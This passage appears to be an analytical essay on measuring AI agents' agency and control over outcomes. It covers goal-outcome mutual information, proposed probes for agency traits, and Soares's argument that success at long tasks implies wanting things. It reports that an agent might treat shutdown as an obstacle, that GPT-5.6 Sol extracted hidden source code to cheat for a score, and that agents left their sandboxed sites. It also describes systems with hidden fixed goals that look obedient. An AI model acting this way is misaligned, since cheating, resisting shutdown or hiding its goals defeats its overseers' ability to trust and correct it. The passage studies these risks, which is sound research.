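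The mutual information between the assigned goal and the final outcome is a better measure, and it is 1 bit in both corridors. It also shows how consistency preserves a goal's influence over time. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent, with equal probability, to leave a sign on "open" or "closed". At each step the agent has a 1% chance of forgetting the instruction and choosing a new aim at random. After 20 steps, the sign's position carries 0.56 bits of information about the instruction. If the chance of forgetting is 5%, it carries only 0.09 bits. If the owner gives the same instruction in every run, both agents score 0, because the goal's influence can be measured only if the goal could have been different.

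An action can predict the future without influencing it. If the agent writes "I will leave it open" in a log that nobody reads, the entry predicts the sign's position but doesn't affect it, because both depend on the instruction. The proof that Song and colleagues adapt from Myers and colleagues relies on the same connection, because in the long run an action predicts the future only through the goal. A high score at a long delay is therefore evidence that the agent is still pursuing the goal, not that one early action had a lasting effect.

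### Consistency without control, and control without consistency

An agent can be very consistent and control almost nothing. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 could add up very long lists of numbers, but nothing beyond its answer depended on the sum. If someone disconnected its email, the shop agent could keep writing sensible orders that never reached a supplier, and it would still get full marks on a test that scored what it tried to do.

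A low score does not show that an agent has little influence either. An agent with access to a warehouse might send goods to a different wrong address every day. Its pass^k would be close to zero, but the goods' destination would still depend heavily on its actions. In a milder example from WebArena, Qwen2.5-32B left the copy of Reddit for outside websites in 43 of 106 runs, most often for the real Reddit. It did badly at the tasks, but its empowerment, as estimated by EELMA, was about the same as that of o3 and GPT-4o mini.

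Sometimes the scaffold provides the consistency. GPT-4o had the same weights in the login runs with and without memory, so the model alone does not account for the 137 successes. This matters to anyone who wants to use the same model with different software.

An environment can also be so easy that almost any sequence of actions completes the task. If 99% of random sequences succeed, an agent that acts at random has a pass^8 of 92%, and by Yudkowsky's measure each success represents only 0.014 bits of optimisation power. A benchmark should therefore report how a random or very simple program does at the same tasks, so that readers can judge how much of a high pass^k is due to the agent rather than the environment.

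### Agency as a set of traits

Boddy and Joseph argue in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that agent benchmarks mix up agency with intelligence. A score for completed tasks, for example, combines an agent's reasoning ability with its tendency to keep going. They propose measuring agency on three dimensions instead:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
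- *Independent operation* is how far it can proceed without asking people for help, by making reasonable assumptions.
- *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when necessary.

Boddy and Joseph suggest measuring these dimensions inside the model with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used probes to find and adjust a chatbot's representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph would train probes on scenarios that involve each dimension, then use "agency sliders" to turn the corresponding activity up or down. Probe readings might be harder for a deceptive model to manipulate than its outputs.

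Boddy and Joseph have so far only proposed this approach. They report no experiments and accept that it needs testing across different agents and fields. Success at reading a user's apparent age is weak evidence that one direction in a model's activity corresponds to goal persistence over hundreds of steps.

It is also unclear whether these traits can be separated from ability, since changing strategy after a failure takes skill. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes small tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. In preliminary results, scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a software benchmark. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation does not prove that adaptability and coding are the same ability. But a measure of agency meant to be independent of intelligence would need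 to differ between equally capable models, and nobody has yet shown this for Boddy and Joseph's dimensions.

Even perfect probes would measure an agent's dispositions rather than its control over the future, since they would give the same reading whether or not the agent's email worked. Rigid preferences can also be a fault, as when Qwen3 kept its old goal after the system prompt changed.

### Does success at long tasks require wanting something?

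The AI safety researcher Nate Soares sees a much closer link between long tasks and agency. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Long tasks take place in a large, partly hidden world that keeps producing unexpected obstacles.
2. A system that moved on to a new target after each obstacle would not reliably reach the one it started with.
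3. Systems that succeed at such tasks must therefore be good at getting round obstacles and returning to the same target.
4. A system "wants" an outcome, in the behavioural sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles.
5. Systems that succeed at long tasks will therefore tend to want things in this sense.

The fourth step is about behaviour, not feelings. Soares, borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, says that nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but that people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. This idea of a goal is close to Flint's definition of an optimising system, and Soares calls his own conclusion almost tautological.

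Soares also claims that a system's target may differ from the one its developers trained it to pursue, though this does not follow from the definition. Human desires for food and company used to lead to more descendants, but people invented birth control, which shows that they were never quite aiming to have descendants. Soares thinks an AI system's goal is likewise very unlikely to match its developers' intentions exactly. If so, a system that is good at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

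Commenters objected that two kinds of wanting are involved. If someone asks a language model how to achieve X, it can suggest ways around each obstacle, and it will do the same for Y if asked. The model and its scaffold together may steer towards X for months, but people can change the target by changing the prompt. A defender of Soares answered that this still counts as wanting, and that whether people can control what a system wants is a separate question. The reply seems right about the definition, but the worry about shutdown still needs its own argument.

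Another commenter imagined an agent whose training rewarded only actions that a human reviewer liked after looking at an hour of work. Such an agent might finish a six-month project while caring only about the reviewer's next verdict, much as an employee can help with a company's long-term plan without caring about it. A later review, published with Soares's post, adds that a system could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict.

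Agents have since become much better at long tasks, as METR's time horizons show. They also work round obstacles, including some put there deliberately, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code to get an answer. Both findings fit the correlation Soares described. But GPT-5.1 dropped one goal and adopted another when its system prompt changed, which fits the reply that people can still choose the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating gives some support to Soares's further claim, since the model was apparently pursuing a high score instead of the work it had been asked to do. None of this settles whether more capable agents will have stable goals that a new prompt can't change.

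### A test of control at a distance

A better test would vary the goal and see how far the outcome follows it. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide a mathematical basis for this. They show that training an agent to get close to randomly chosen goals also raises a lower bound on the mutual information between goal and state:

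I(goal; state) ≥ average of [log q(goal | state) − log p(goal)]

Here p is the probability of choosing each goal, and q is an observer's estimate of the goal from the state the agent reached. If the observer can usually guess the goal from that state, the state depends on the goal. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) adds a time horizon by using a similar bound for the state n steps after a given start.

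A version for language-model agents could use a simulated shop. On the first day, the owner randomly chooses which of four products should fill the window on the last day, and tells the agent once. The instruction must not stay in the system prompt, as it does in many tests, because then the agent would never have to remember its goal. The agent does ordinary work until the deadline, which is 1, 30 or 180 simulated days away, and staff occasionally rearrange the window. In some runs, the researchers delete the agent's notes and history after the first day.

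An agent that always succeeds scores 2 bits. One that succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise shows each of the other three products equally often, scores 0.64 bits. Because the owner draws lots, any real link between the goal and the window must come from the instruction, provided that nobody except the agent acts on it. The researchers should also run the shop with the agent switched off, to see whether the outcomes change. These are the results one would expect in idealised cases:

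| System | 1 day | 180 days | 180 days, records deleted | Do outcomes change without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal, but its tools do nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |
| Has working tools, but keeps changing its aim | Up to 2 bits | About 0 bits | About 0 bits | Yes |
| Relies on the scaffold's notes | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| Works in a shop where the window always ends up the same | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |
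| Pursues a fixed target of its own | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |

The system with useless tools and the one in the unchanging shop get the same results because neither can control the window. The last system may have a great deal of control, but its owner does not. If every request in the test had been for that system's favourite product, it would have looked perfectly obedient.

Deleting different records would show which information the agent depends on. If the researchers remove the goal but leave the stock records and the promises to suppliers, the agent would probably still run the shop competently but get the window wrong. If they remove only the promises, it would probably get the window right but anger some suppliers.

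The main difficulty is the cost of doing enough runs. Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high in small samples. With four goals and four outcomes, an agent with no influence would score about 0.3 bits on average in 20 runs and about 0.03 in 200. Doing 200 runs as long as those of Vending-Bench 2 would be very expensive. Researchers could get more data from each run by giving the agent dozens of separate instructions with different deadlines, but the results would not be independent, because an agent that lost its notes would then fail many of them at once.
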